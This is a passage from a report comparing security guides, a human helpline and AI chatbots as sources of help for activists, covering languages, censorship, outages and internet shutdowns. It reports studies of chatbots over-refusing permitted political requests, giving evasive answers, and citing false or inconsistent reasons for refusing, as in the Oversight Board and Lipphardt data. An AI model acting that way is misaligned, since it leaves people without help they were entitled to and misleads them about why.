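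EFF's *Other translations* page links to parts of the guide that trainers and volunteers have translated into Bengali, Georgian, Igbo, Indonesian, Khmer, Luganda, Romanian, Swahili, Twi, Yoruba and several smaller languages of Myanmar and Mozambique. Most of these translations come from Localization Lab, a non-profit that translates digital-security tools and guides. There are 17 guides in Swahili and three in Igbo.

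EFF warns that it has not checked these translations and can't vouch that they are accurate or up to date. It tells readers who are in doubt to compare them with the latest version on its own site. This helps a trainer who reads English, but not someone who reads none of the site's languages. Some of the translations are probably old. The Georgian and Romanian lists, for example, have separate guides to Signal for iPhone and Android, whereas EFF's current indexes have only one.

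Access Now's helpline works in ten languages, only six of which are also on EFF's language menu. The table compares coverage for some of the languages activists might use to look for help.

| Language | EFF's own version | Outside translation linked by EFF | Access Now's helpline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese | Most guides | Yes, in traditional characters | No |
| Burmese | 23 of 41 guides | No | No |
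| Pashto | 6 of 41 guides in an older index | No | No |
| Swahili | No | 17 guides | No |
| Georgian | No | 10 guides | No |
| Ukrainian | No | No | Yes |
| Persian | No | No | No |

The table covers only one guide and one helpline, so a "no" doesn't mean that nobody publishes advice in that language. For example, none of the ten Georgian guides is about attending a protest, but Access Now has published a guide for protesters in Georgia.

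The helpline's staff don't translate messages with AI, so for other languages it relies partly on referrals to regional groups. A referral takes time, and the person has to trust a second organisation. But unlike a translator, the regional group may know which phone companies cooperate with the police.

### Security advice in languages other than English

A Persian speaker who finds nothing on EFF's site can ask ChatGPT in Persian and get an answer in the same language. If she would otherwise have had no advice, this could be one of the largest gains a chatbot offers. How often the answer would be right is unknown. The two main tests of chatbot security advice used only English, and no published study appears to have graded such advice in any other language.

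Research on political questions gives some reason for caution. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, asked ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard (now Gemini) about politics in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The chatbots gave false information more often in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than the older models, but also did worse in those two languages.

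Newer models have probably narrowed this gap. But Russian is one of the most common languages online. Models have had far less text to learn from in Pashto or Igbo, and they may make mistakes more often in those languages.

Security advice, unlike answers to questions about politicians, also depends on the exact names of menu items. A phone set to Persian has Persian menus, with wording that Apple or Google chose. A chatbot that learned the steps mainly from English pages may translate the English name of a setting literally, so the user looks for an item that isn't there. Wrong directions through menus were already the most common error in Prakash and colleagues' test in English. A user can get around this by sending the chatbot a screenshot, if the screen shows nothing she needs to keep private.

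It may be safer to ask the chatbot to translate EFF's current English page than to ask it a security question directly, because EFF's staff have reviewed the advice on the page and only the translation is unchecked. But web browsers have been able to translate pages for years, so translation should count as help people already had without chatbots. With a chatbot, the reader can also ask what a sentence means or how it applies to her phone. Someone with an old Georgian translation could ask which parts differ from the current English version.

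Researchers could measure accuracy in other languages without a new benchmark by translating the HelpBench questions and having native speakers with security experience apply the existing rubrics. The translators would have to adapt some questions, because someone in Lagos would report a scam to a different place than someone in Ohio.

### Knowledge of local conditions

Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes a test of how well chatbots advise workers in China. Gazzetta, which researches ways of getting useful information to people, put five scenarios to DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini:

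- basic rights in an electronics factory in Guangdong
- "996" overtime, which means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, at technology companies in Hangzhou
- organising collective action at work
- the Jasic case of 2018, in which the authorities arrested workers who had tried to form an independent union in Shenzhen
- coordinating a protest by delivery drivers through the messaging app WeChat

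Although these questions are about labour rights, anyone who advises activists on security also needs to know what the authorities tolerate, whom they arrest, and which organisations still exist.

ChatGPT's answers were the least suited to China. It offered petition formats, draft emails and checklists of evidence for arbitration. For support, it suggested Yirenping, which had shut down years earlier, and China Labor Watch, which operates from abroad. Gazzetta warns that a worker who tried to contact them could attract surveillance. On the Jasic case, ChatGPT concluded that the workers had been too isolated and should have connected with more mature support networks, although the government was trying to prevent such networks from forming.

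Gemini did better, partly because it could search the web for current information and legal precedents. It explained that the authorities had suppressed the Jasic workers for being organised and having outside support, not for their demands. Its practical advice was weaker. It repeatedly told workers to consult a labour lawyer, but most of them can't easily find one they can afford and trust.

DeepSeek, the Chinese model, gave the most detailed local advice when it answered. It confirmed that 996 schedules are illegal and gave, unprompted, addresses and phone numbers for the labour authorities in Hangzhou. It also described how to find allies among colleagues, agree on demands, protect the group's spokespeople, and plan for failure. But it refused some questions altogether and answered others only when the testers worded them in certain ways. It could also give different results when they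 asked the same question twice.

Gazzetta concludes that a censored Chinese chatbot may give better practical advice than uncensored Western ones. The evidence for this is thin. The test covered five scenarios and three chatbots, and Gazzetta doesn't report how many times it ran each one, how it scored the answers, or whether anyone called the phone numbers. Detailed advice can also be wrong. DeepSeek told the testers that acting collectively is always safer than acting alone, which is hard to reconcile with the arrests in the Jasic case.

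The finding about outdated referrals matters most for digital security. Funding cuts have recently closed several help desks for activists, and a model trained before they closed may still recommend them. Emailing an address that no longer works wastes time in an emergency. If somebody hostile has taken over the organisation's old domain, the email could also reveal who is asking for help. A chatbot that checks the organisation's website before recommending it would avoid some of these mistakes. Outdated guides can also list closed helplines.

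Gazzetta also points out that a worker who repeatedly tries to get around DeepSeek's restrictions probably leaves a record of what she wanted to know. The company that holds that record is under the authority of the government she may be worried about.

### When local knowledge comes from state media

Much of what a model can learn about a country comes from text in that country's language, and in some countries the government controls much of this text. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes research in the journal *Nature* in which researchers found more than three million documents linked to Chinese state media in a public dataset that developers use to train models. The researchers also found that several commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such material 3% to almost 10% of the time.

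The researchers trained Llama 2, an open-weight model, further on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state to test this material's effect. Almost 80% of the time, the retrained model gave answers more favourable to Beijing than the original model did. The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on commercial models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88.2% of the time, GPT-4o 84%, GPT-3.5 72.6% and Claude Sonnet 68.8%. If the language made no difference, each figure would be about 50%.

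The researchers found a similar pattern when they put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to four models. Where the press was less free, the models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's main language than in English.

None of these prompts asked for security advice, but a threat model depends partly on an accurate view of the government. Someone who asks in her own language whether the police can read her messages, or what happens to people they detain, might get a more reassuring answer than she would in English. Instructions for encrypting a phone are much less likely to change in this way, because state media say little about the subject. People who read two languages can ask about their government in both and compare the answers, but this check is harder for those who read only their own language, who gain most from a chatbot that speaks it.

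### Refusals to criticise governments

The best evidence on refusals by fairly recent models comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta.

The Board chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, it chose four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution or ruling party, and the government in general. It then made seven requests about each target, five times per model. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer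 and a satirical limerick), three were for yes-or-no opinions, and two were for content that justified or joked about violence.

The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such difference. The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions, and they refused almost all requests involving violence.

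The average hides large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

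Another part of the study compares Taiwan with the other permissive jurisdictions, and its figures for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models conflict with these. The most likely explanation is that the Board attached some of the figures to the wrong models, since correcting that would make the two sets agree.

The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for the others, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only five jurisdictions, and the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27. The laws don't fully explain the refusals, since Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

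The models often gave reasons for refusing, but the reasons were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once on the grounds that it couldn't target any political figure in any country. Yet it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia, where that law doesn't apply. The Board can't tell whether this pattern of refusals comes from the training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions.

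The Board sent every request in English, through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters turned off. People who use the companies' own apps may get more or fewer refusals. The study also can't show how the chatbots would respond to someone in Bangkok asking in Thai.

### How the maker and the language affect refusals

The company that built the model can matter more than the language of the question. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

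When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the American models refused no more than 2.8% of the time. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused much less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain the whole gap. Pan and Xu suspect the cause is Chinese regulation, which requires companies to restrict political content, though they acknowledge that their study can't prove it.

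Some answers were worse than refusals, because a person who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Most of the models in the study date from 2023. The Board's newer results don't contradict the study, because they concern a different kind of request. An American model may explain who Liu Xiaobo was but decline to write a flyer against Xi Jinping.

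Urman and Makhortykh found a case where language mattered a great deal. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when the information was available through Google's own search engine.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026) is a much larger study and covers more languages. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues wrote 1,118 statements and questions likely to cause trouble, on politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous subjects, and translated them into 13 languages. They collected more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, using VPNs to send the prompts to online models from up to 12 countries.

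Lipphardt and colleagues counted a reply as moderated if the model refused to answer (hard moderation) or if the reply was evasive, incomplete, misleading or full of disclaimers (soft moderation). Zulu had the highest overall moderation rate, at 33.8%, and Portuguese the lowest, at 22.4%. German had the most outright refusals, at 13.3%, while Zulu had the most soft moderation, at 24.9%. The researchers speculate that models are overcautious in Zulu because they were trained on little Zulu text.

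Moderation also varied with the location of the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same set of political statements about Germany more than 50% of the time when the request came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The researchers usually sent each prompt only once from each place, so some of this variation may be chance.

These rates don't measure how often people lost useful information. Many of the prompts were hateful, and a reply that rejected a slur instead of endorsing it could count as moderation. The researchers' own classifier flagged about 54% of replies as soft moderation, while two commercial models flagged about 16%. If these detection tools work less well on Zulu than on English, they may have produced part of the difference between languages.

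### From political speech to security advice

All of these studies tested political or otherwise sensitive content. None measured how often chatbots refuse to explain encryption, Tor or what to do before a protest, so the 34% figure for Saudi Arabia may not apply to security questions from people there.

The refusal rate for security questions could well be much lower. A question about locking a phone doesn't have to name the king or ask for propaganda. When the Board's models refused to write flyers, their replies often mentioned that the flyers could put people in danger, and advice on protecting a phone reduces that danger. In the models' opinions on protesting, 57% of the 232 answers that advised against it in restrictive jurisdictions mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of such answers for permissive ones. A model whose answers take danger into account might be more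 likely to help with security, and might add a useful warning.

But the reasons models give for refusing are a poor guide to the actual cause. If a model has learned to be cautious whenever certain countries come up, it may be cautious about harmless questions too. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. A question about securing a phone before a march in Phnom Penh is more political. The user could leave out the city and the march, but then the advice wouldn't account for Cambodian law or police practice there.

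An evasive answer could do more harm than a refusal because the reader has no way of knowing that something is missing. In Lipphardt and colleagues' study, moderated replies had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others. A short answer to a security question may leave out an essential step, such as turning off cloud backups.

The Oversight Board's design would work for security advice with few changes. Researchers could ask how to prepare a phone for a protest in each of the ten jurisdictions, in English and in the local language, and from inside the country where possible. They would record refusals and have local specialists grade the other answers. The results would distinguish refusals from answers in poor Khmer, for example, and from answers in good Khmer that give advice meant for the United States.

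Until somebody runs such a test, the choice of chatbot is probably the part of the problem that users can most easily change. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer the Board asked for, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more than half of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions. Switching is harder in China, because the leading American companies don't offer their chatbots there and the domestic models that people can easily open refused most often in Pan and Xu's study.

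## Getting help during a crisis

An activist whose friend is in a police van may have only minutes to get help, too little time to compare chatbots. A service can help her only if it is running and has capacity for her request, she can reach it, and it can do what the emergency requires.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is running for 98 of every 100 people who need it in an emergency, 60% of those 98 can reach it, and advice is enough to solve half the problems they bring. The chatbot then helps about 29 of the 100. In practice, these conditions tend to fail together, because governments often cut off the internet during the same protests and wars that lead to arrests.

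### When the helpline is full

Access Now's helpline normally replies within two hours, but requests peak during elections, protests and wars. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that the helpline once had 50,000 requests at the same time, from a country he would not name that had protests, a heavy internet shutdown and censorship of social media. People there had written a template message to the helpline and were sharing it. He thinks the senders were genuine and had no other option.

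Dividing 50,000 requests among a team of 25 gives each member 2,000, which would take about eight working weeks at ten minutes per request. The total is also about twelve times the number of requests the helpline reported for all of 2024, so either the peak came later or the annual totals leave out most messages of this kind.

Al-Maskati acknowledges that the helpline can't support everyone during a crisis. Its staff filter requests and vet people they don't know. They also ask regional help desks, whose staff know the country better, to share the vetting and take some cases.

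Fewer help desks are available now. Al-Maskati counts at least six that disappeared after the United States cut its funding. Their former staff wrote to ask Access Now to take over their open cases. Access Now used to refer requests outside its own work to other groups, but it can now do so much less often.

Access Now's *How U.S. funding cuts expose civil society to digital attacks* explains that the cuts affect both the help desks and the people they serve. Some help desks are closing, and others are dropping services or staff. Activist groups and newsrooms are losing their own security experts, equipment and software, which makes them easier to attack. Britain, France and the Netherlands have also announced aid cuts. Access Now takes no US government money for its programmes, but Al-Maskati says its other funders now have more organisations to rescue. A funder that used to give $200,000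 might now offer $100,000, and Access Now has frozen hiring.

Access Now is asking for donations, so it has a reason to stress the damage, and the figure of six is its director's count. But if he is even roughly right, more people are asking for help and fewer can give it.

A chatbot has no comparable queue. Staff hours limit a helpline's capacity, and one case can occupy a specialist for weeks. A chatbot company runs many copies of the same model, and each copy answers a question within seconds or minutes before taking the next. Users can start without being vetted. The large companies serve hundreds of millions of people, so 50,000 more in one country would add little to the load. People with free accounts may run into a usage limit, but that limit doesn't depend on how many of their neighbours are also in trouble.

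The chatbot therefore adds most when the helpline is overwhelmed. Someone whose message is number 40,000 in the inbox can't count on the helpline, so her alternative to the chatbot is a guide, a friend or nothing. However, the chatbot's help ends once it has answered, while helpline staff try to stay with a case until the person has her account back.

### When the chatbot is down

Chatbots also go down, and they seem to be doing so more often. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting website Downdetector, used US reports to count the days on which an AI app received more than ten times its usual number of complaints. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major apps had a total of six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, or more than two days in five. The other three averaged four each, or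 about one day in 22.

These figures overstate the problem for someone in an emergency. A bad day may include only an hour of trouble, and an app that gains users gets more complaints even if it is no less reliable. That person could usually wait or switch to another chatbot.

Switching to another chatbot doesn't always work. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, according to *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor. A saved guide would have been a better backup that day than a second chatbot.

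A government can also take a model away from everyone. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both off for all customers, which it did the same day. Its other models kept working, so users could switch to an older Claude model with some loss of quality. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks later. But most of the world's activists are foreign nationals under American law, and an order covering every model would have cut them all off within hours.

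### Where companies don't offer their chatbots

The companies themselves don't offer their chatbots in some countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* leaves out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela and North Korea. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out all of these and others, including Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Sudan, South Sudan and Yemen. Dissidents in many of these places face extreme danger, and some have very few local alternatives.

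Neither company gives its reasons in these lists. Voidly (2026), a company that measures censorship and makes a VPN, attributes the gaps in Iran, Russia, Cuba, Belarus, Syria and Venezuela to American sanctions and export controls. It found that Google does not offer Gemini in those six countries either.

A VPN can make a user appear to be somewhere else, but it is an unreliable workaround. OpenAI warns in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend the accounts of people who connect from places it doesn't support. It also blocks people who pay with a card from such a place. An activist in Minsk could therefore lose her account in the middle of an emergency. Travellers can have trouble logging in too, so a reporter who flies home to Belarus may lose access to the chatbot she used to plan the trip.

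### Where governments block them

As far as anyone has measured, AI companies withhold their chatbots more often than governments block them. The main evidence comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which collects tests from volunteers' devices of whether websites open normally. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analysed two weeks of OONI's results from April 2026. In China, every test of ChatGPT and Gemini failed, but all 14 tests of Claude's website succeeded. Being able to open the site is little use to people in China, because Anthropic doesn't let them sign up.

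People in China can find the same service blocked by both their government and the company that runs it. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes how OpenAI cut off Chinese developers who had been using its models through its programming interface, when the government already blocked ChatGPT.

The evidence of blocking elsewhere is thin. Voidly also reports "interference" in Russia, where between 3.8% and 8.1% of tests had problems. But it applies the same label to the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, none of which is known for blocking ChatGPT, so much of the reported interference is probably ordinary connection trouble. Voidly makes a VPN, which gives it a commercial reason to find censorship. The *Year in Review* from OONI lists pages that OONI has created to track blocks on social media, news sites and anti-censorship tools, but none for chatbots.

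Governments can also restrict part of a chatbot's output. In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting Turkey's president, the republic's founder and religious values. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) puts the number at about 50. The block wouldn't stop anyone from asking Grok how to encrypt a phone, but it suggests that governments have started to treat chatbots like other media they censor.

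### Internet shutdowns

Which chatbots a company offers hardly matters during an internet shutdown. Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition, a network of more than 366 organisations that campaign against shutdowns, documented at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since they began counting in 2016. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) links 125 of these to armed conflict, 64 to protests and political instability, 12 to elections and 11 to school exams, and some had more than one trigger. Seventy-five of the 313 shutdowns continued into 2026.

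Just over half of the shutdowns were in Myanmar and India. The table shows the six countries with the most shutdowns and whether the companies offer their chatbots there when the internet is working.

| Country | Shutdowns in 2025 | ChatGPT offered | Claude offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 95 | Yes | No |
| India | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | 19 | No | No |
| Iran | 11 | No | No |
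| Tanzania | 8 | Yes | Yes |

The total of 313 shutdowns doesn't measure how often people lost access to chatbots, because the coalition counts very different events. Tanzania shut down the internet nationwide for five days from 29 October 2025, while its security forces were shooting people after the election. Algeria and Jordan only blocked messaging apps during exams, so ChatGPT would have kept working. Many shutdowns affect a single district.

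Togo partly shut down the internet after protests in June 2025. The authorities blocked Signal, Telegram, Facebook, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo. From 1 July to 5 September, they also slowed the internet so much between 9 a.m. and midnight that it was practically useless. During that period, a protester could have asked a chatbot for help overnight, but not if the police stopped her during the day.

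During an internet shutdown, people often can't tell what has gone wrong. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns they studied. Someone whose chatbot won't load may blame her phone, her VPN or the company, and waste an hour trying to fix the wrong problem. Shutdowns around elections and exams are easier to prepare for because the dates are known in advance.

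Satellite internet gets around a shutdown only some of the time. Governments and armed groups cut it off 14 times in seven countries in 2025, up from four times the year before. Their methods included seizing terminals and jamming signals.

### Iran's blackouts in 2026

Iran had two internet blackouts in the first five months of 2026. The first lasted 20 days in January, during nationwide protests in which thousands of people died. The second began shortly after the United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February and lasted 88 days. The monitoring group NetBlocks considers it the longest national shutdown on record. During the second blackout, access to the global internet stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, according to NetBlocks figures reported by SBS.

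Alp Toker of NetBlocks told Middle East Eye that ordinary VPNs, the usual advice for getting around censorship, did not work. Some people with technical skills reached the outside internet through the country's domestic network, but the connection was unreliable and the authorities were tightening their controls. Others used Starlink satellite terminals, which were contraband and could get the user into serious trouble. The government also gave a few media figures and outlets their own access.

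A chatbot trained before the war would probably have recommended a VPN, as most guides do. One with web search might have found Toker's warning, but hardly anyone who needed the warning could have asked for it. The few who could ask would mainly have needed to know that they risked arrest for owning a terminal.

Ordinary Iranians could still use a slow domestic network with state-controlled news and messaging services. This was dangerous because an activist who had lost Signal might be tempted to contact her group on a state-controlled app. Someone would have had to warn her before the blackout.

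Iran's internet connection returned gradually. On 28 May, two days after the government began to lift the blackout, OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reported that the ability of devices to connect was at 86% of its earlier level, but the amount of data they carried was at about 40%. In *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026), the conflict-monitoring group ACLED reported on 5 June that access was still extremely slow and that the VPNs many people had relied on no longer worked or cost too much.

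Even with a normal connection, Iranians have trouble getting help. Chatbots are officially unavailable to them, and neither EFF's guide nor Access Now's helpline covers Persian. Many Iranians already needed a VPN to use ChatGPT, so they would have lost access as soon as their VPN failed.

### What still works offline

A shutdown cuts people off from both the helpline and the chatbot, so neither has an advantage. People are left with whatever help they already have on their phones, on paper or nearby.

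A saved or printed guide is the cheapest way to prepare. It needs little or no electricity, and its instructions don't change from one reading to the next. EFF's Spanish pocket guide for protesters is well suited to saving or printing. But the reader has to decide alone which page applies, and police who search her may ask why she has it. She could copy the few things she is most likely to need, such as a lawyer's number, onto an ordinary-looking card.

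An open-weight model on a laptop can answer follow-up questions, which a printed page can't do. The user has to install it while she still has a connection, which may be difficult. Voidly's June 2026 analysis found that 16 countries block Hugging Face, the main site for downloading such models, including China, Egypt, Iran, Myanmar, Pakistan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The laptop also needs power, and a model small enough to run on it will probably make more mistakes than the large commercial ones. The model could explain how to encrypt a memory card full of protest videos, but it has no information about events after its training ended, such as which roads the police have closed.

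People nearby often know what is happening locally. In January 2025, Myanmar's military cut internet and phone lines in Tamu township while it was bombing towns in the area. An aid worker explained that residents had learned that a lost signal meant an airstrike was coming, so they went to underground shelters as soon as it dropped. A guide or chatbot is unlikely to have told them this first. People nearby can also hold a phone, pass on a message by hand or walk to a lawyer's office. But they can be wrong about technology, as the studies of protesters in Britain and Hong Kong found, so a group does best with both local knowledge and a guide saved in advance.

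### CPJ's chatbot on WhatsApp

In May 2024, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a non-profit that defends press freedom, announced a WhatsApp safety chatbot that works partly like a guide (CPJ, 2024). A journalist adds its number to her contacts, sends "Hello" and chooses from a menu of prepared material on subjects such as digital safety, risk assessment, reporting from war zones and unexploded weapons. CPJ had begun with a limited version in 2023 for journalists covering Russia's war in Ukraine.

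People at CPJ prepared the material, so a menu of this kind is much less likely to include a setting that doesn't exist. It also has no queue. But it can't find out which phone the journalist has or detect that she has chosen the wrong topic. In those respects it is closer to a guide than to ChatGPT.

The main advantage of a WhatsApp chatbot in a crisis is that many journalists already have the app and know how to use it under stress. Answers they have already received stay in the chat, so they can read them after the connection fails. Anyone who searches the phone can read them too. The chatbot also depends on WhatsApp, which governments often block. Iran, for example, blocked it during its war with Israel in 2025.

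### After an arrest

Even an available chatbot may be unable to do what is needed in an emergency. For example, after police arrest an organiser and take her phone, a friend might ask a chatbot what to do.

Advice can cover much of what the friend needs to do. She should call a lawyer first. She should assume that the police can read the organiser's messages and might write to people in the organiser's name, so the group needs a new chat without the organiser's account and a way to verify each member's identity. The group should also change the passwords of any accounts it shares with the organiser, log out the organiser's devices, and warn people whose names are on the phone. A frightened person can easily forget one of these steps or do them in the wrong order, so getting a clear list within seconds is very useful.

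The organiser's own accounts are harder to secure. Her friend doesn't have the passwords, and a social media company won't lock an account just because a stranger asks. Al-Maskati's team regularly secures the accounts of people under arrest. A helpline can check the friend's story and then take it to someone at the company, who has reason to trust a request from an organisation the company knows. A chatbot could help the friend write the same request, but it would go through the ordinary form with everyone else's.

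Some steps also need a lawyer's judgement. Deleting the organiser's messages remotely might protect her contacts, but in some countries it could lead to a charge of destroying evidence. A chatbot can warn of this risk and perhaps look up the law. It can't go to the police station, find out where the police are holding her or learn what they already know.

### A hijacked account

How much advice can help with a hijacked account depends on what the intruder has changed. If only the password has changed, the owner can often recover the account herself. She should use the company's official recovery page and secure her email first, since an intruder who controls it can reset her other passwords. She should then log out all other devices, remove any recovery address or phone number she doesn't recognise, and turn on two-factor authentication. Meanwhile, she should warn her contacts through another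 channel, because the intruder may be writing to them.

A chatbot can do this well, particularly if the user describes what she sees on the screen. It can also supply necessary steps that the companies' own help pages often leave out.

If an intruder has replaced the email address and phone number on an account, the recovery page may send its codes to the intruder. The account's owner then needs somebody at the company to look at the account's history and decide who owns it, because more advice won't get it back. A helpline with contacts at the company can vouch for the owner. For a journalist whose inbox contains messages from sources, getting a reply today instead of next week may matter more than any instruction she could follow.

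A chatbot could also make things worse by giving a false support number that it found on the web or made up. Criminals pose as account-recovery services, and someone desperate to regain access to their account may give them the codes they need.

### Suspected spyware

If a journalist receives a message that appears to be from Apple and warns of mercenary spyware, a chatbot can help her check whether it is genuine, for instance by having her sign in to her Apple account, where a real warning should also appear. It can tell her not to wipe the phone, to keep sensitive conversations off it and to use a different device to ask for help.

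Good general advice can destroy evidence that an investigator needs. Al-Maskati recommends restarting a device twice a day, but after a spyware warning, a restart may remove both the spyware and some of its traces. Whether the person at risk should stop the surveillance immediately or preserve more evidence depends on the danger she is in, and she should ask a forensic specialist if she can reach one quickly.

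A chatbot could give her a little more help by guiding her through installing a free program that searches a phone's backup for traces of known spyware, then explaining the results. A match would be important, but finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the phone was free of spyware. She would have to be careful what she showed the chatbot, since a backup can contain years of private messages.

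Specialists can look for traces that nobody has published, as Access Now and its partners did in the Azerbaijani case, and compare her phone with those of other targets. Until they have examined her phone, neither she nor a chatbot can know whether the attack succeeded, but she still has to decide what to tell her sources.

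## Whether the gains go only to dissidents

A journalist who has received a spyware warning and an officer from the service that attacked her can ask the same chatbot the same question. If it helps them both, the help she gets may overstate how much chatbots improve her safety.

One argument holds that the officer gains next to nothing:

- Advice on securing a phone or an account is defensive. It helps people protect their own data, not break into somebody else's.
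- State security services already employ trained staff who know this advice.
- An answer adds value only if the user would have done worse without it.
- The gains therefore go to people without trained staff, which means dissidents.

The point about added value is sound, and the claims about defensive advice and trained staff are each partly true. But even if both claims were entirely true, they wouldn't show that the gains go only to dissidents, because many other people have no trained staff. Most are ordinary customers with a hacked account or a suspicious email, and nobody minds if they gain. A village police station, a drug dealer and an abusive husband may have no security staff either, so they could gain too.

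### Defensive and offensive questions

Much security advice is defensive. A long passcode protects the phone of the person who chooses it, and reading the same advice doesn't help an officer unlock it. Engineers design good encryption to stay secure even when an adversary knows exactly how it works.

Other precautions work only while the adversary doesn't know about them. A code word or a hiding place for a memory card is useless once the police have heard of it. A good answer also has to tell the user what a precaution leaves exposed, such as copies of deleted messages in a backup, and an officer can use that warning to decide where to look. Public guides have always faced this problem. Leaving the warnings out would probably hurt dissidents more than police, because police who regularly seize phones can learn the same things from them.

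It can also be hard to tell a defensive question from an offensive one. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon searched WildChat for security prompts and found some that could have come from either an attacker or a defender. For example, one user told the chatbot to act as a security consultant and list 100 ways to attack a web browser, so that "we can review and fix them".

The team sorted 450 of the prompts by purpose. It classed 53 (11.8%) as defensive and 31 (6.9%) as harmful or offensive. The largest group was 150 requests for general knowledge, many of them exam questions.

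The researchers drew 50 prompts from each of nine topics, however common the topic was, so these figures don't show that defenders outnumber attackers by 53 to 31. If one topic accounted for 1% of all security prompts and a fifth of its prompts were harmful, those harmful prompts would make up 2.2% of the sample (10 of 450) but only 0.2% of all security prompts. The researchers also excluded conversations that WildChat had flagged as toxic, which probably lowered the harmful count. They used only English prompts, from a website whose users tend to be interested in technology.

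The labels are also broad. "Harmful" covers a user who wanted to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled, and "defensive" covers people who wanted to waste a scammer's time. Only about nine of the 31 harmful prompts were aimed at a particular person. The labels also describe the request, not the person making it, so an activist and an officer who asked how disappearing messages work would both count under general knowledge.

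OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a more encouraging estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. But this is an upper figure, covers only scams, and counts uses rather than harm. One successful scam can cost a victim more than several correct warnings save.

### What accounts linked to the Chinese state asked for

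OpenAI has published the most detailed evidence of how people who work for a state use a chatbot. Its October 2025 report describes users apparently linked to Chinese government entities. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI banned all of these accounts. The table lists the requests that bear most on dissidents and on the value of a refusal.

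| Report | Request | ChatGPT's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
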